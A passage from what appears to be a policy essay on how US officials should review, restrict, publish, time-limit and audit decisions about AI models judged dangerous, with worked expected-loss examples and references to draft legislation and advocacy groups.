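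The export order against Anthropic, which the government did not publish, is the best argument for involving a judge. A judge would have made the government present its evidence and let Anthropic answer it. The comparison with weaker models, which cast doubt on the whole case, would have come up at the first hearing. Judges also make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. Developers may be more willing to report a danger if they know officials cannot shut them down without a judge's approval.

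Officials would answer that a judge cannot test the model either, that some evidence comes from intelligence services, and that attackers may act during the hearing. How much the last point matters depends on how quickly harm builds up. Suppose a model is already on sale, the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true, and the 100 points of damage would build up evenly over 100 days. Each day the ministry waits before choosing Restrict then adds about 0.1 points to the expected loss, so a week's hearing adds 0.7. If attackers would instead do half the damage in the first week, the same hearing adds nearly 7.

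If a model is not yet on sale, a hearing causes no further loss as long as it ends before release. The ministry has four weeks, so it could ask a judge before acting. If a model is already on sale, officials should be able to impose a short restriction themselves and defend it before a judge within days. Under the systemic risk exception in banking, officials similarly act over a weekend and explain themselves afterwards.

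### What officials record and publish

The April meeting with the banks left no record. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes guidance for such meetings that goes beyond the written summary described earlier. Officials would set out in advance what justifies calling one:

- a credible technical assessment that a model's abilities far exceed what came before
- evidence that those abilities work on software that the firms use
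- a finding that the usual channels are inadequate

Chief executives would have to attend in person, and the list would include major energy and healthcare organisations as well as banks. Healthcare is the most useful addition, since hospitals may be easier targets than large banks. Officials could still call a meeting on weaker evidence than the conditions require.

The blog also gives an example of a government skipping this preparation. After the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, the Transportation Security Administration issued emergency rules for pipelines and then spent two years revising them.

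The dispute over the unpublished August framework is about how much of the procedure outsiders should see. The framework's supporters can argue that publishing a threshold would help developers cheat and let hostile governments learn what the United States considers dangerous. Confidentiality also protects trade secrets, and companies may share more if they trust that their information will stay confidential.

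On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and 27 other groups, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the president to publish the framework. ARI (2026) argued that the review lets officials deny the public access to a model, and that sharing the rules with only the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage. The groups wanted Congress to see the framework before it legislates, but accepted that some parts might have to stay secret.

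The groups have the better argument about the framework itself. The developers with the most to gain from gaming the rules attended the August briefing and already know the rules, so secrecy mainly hides them from Congress, smaller laboratories and the public. Keeping the test questions and the exact score that triggers a review secret is easier to justify. The government could still publish which kinds of model it reviews, how long a review may last, who decides and how a company can object.

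Only people with a security clearance can check a decision made on secret evidence. The ministry should therefore record how likely it thinks the claim is to be true, why it thinks so and what evidence would change its estimate.

### When measures expire

The June executive order has no expiry date or review clause, and the export order had no public expiry date. By contrast, the task force has 120 days to settle its approach, and its advice on liability lasts for 12 months. The Great American AI Act draft would end the legal basis of CAISI, the federal tester, three years after becoming law and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks that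 overriding state laws makes it harmful as written. If Congress did not act within those three years, the states would regain their powers just as CAISI lost its legal basis.

Whether a restriction should lapse automatically depends on what officials have learned since imposing it. Suppose the ministry chooses Restrict for 30 days when the claim has a 20 percent chance of being true. If a test that is right 90 percent of the time fails to confirm the claim, the chance falls to about 3 percent and Allow is best, so the restriction should end. If nobody has run a test, the chance is still 20 percent, and letting the restriction lapse would raise the expected loss from 10 to 20.

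An expiry date also gives a developer that wants Allow a reason to delay the test. The ministry can prevent this by counting only the days on which testers have adequate access. Days of delay that are the government's fault should still count, because otherwise an agency might never get round to testing. An official who wants to renew the restriction should have to say what testers found, or why they could not test.

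A Block needs a shorter time limit than a Restrict because a forgotten Block does much more harm, but the limit should still leave officials enough time to renew the Block before it lapses.

### Who reviews the decision

Nobody is required to review a US government decision on a dangerous model. The draft Great American AI Act would make CAISI send Congress a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. Congress could see how many incidents were reported but not whether officials had handled any of them well, and CAISI would be reporting on its own work.

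Most reviews so far have been voluntary or partial. OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, examine the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI notes that the limited scope of such investigations left important questions unanswered. EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent testing failures came from faulty test environments that years-old security standards would have prevented, and suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime.

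Congress could also review decisions itself. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, House Democrats were preparing before the November elections for a select committee on AI that could compel evidence if they regained control. Politicians may prefer to investigate decisions that embarrass their opponents, so a permanent auditor like the GAO would be better for routine reviews. It would need staff with security clearances and the power to see the claims that officials dismissed.

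The reviewer may have better evidence than the officials who made the decision, because weaker models catch up. A year later, testers may be able to study the disputed capability in a model that anyone can buy, and ask the original developer for its test records. They could then check officials' estimates against the results. If officials gave each claim in a large group a 20 percent chance of being true, about a fifth should prove true. This check needs many claims, which is a reason to keep records from the first one.
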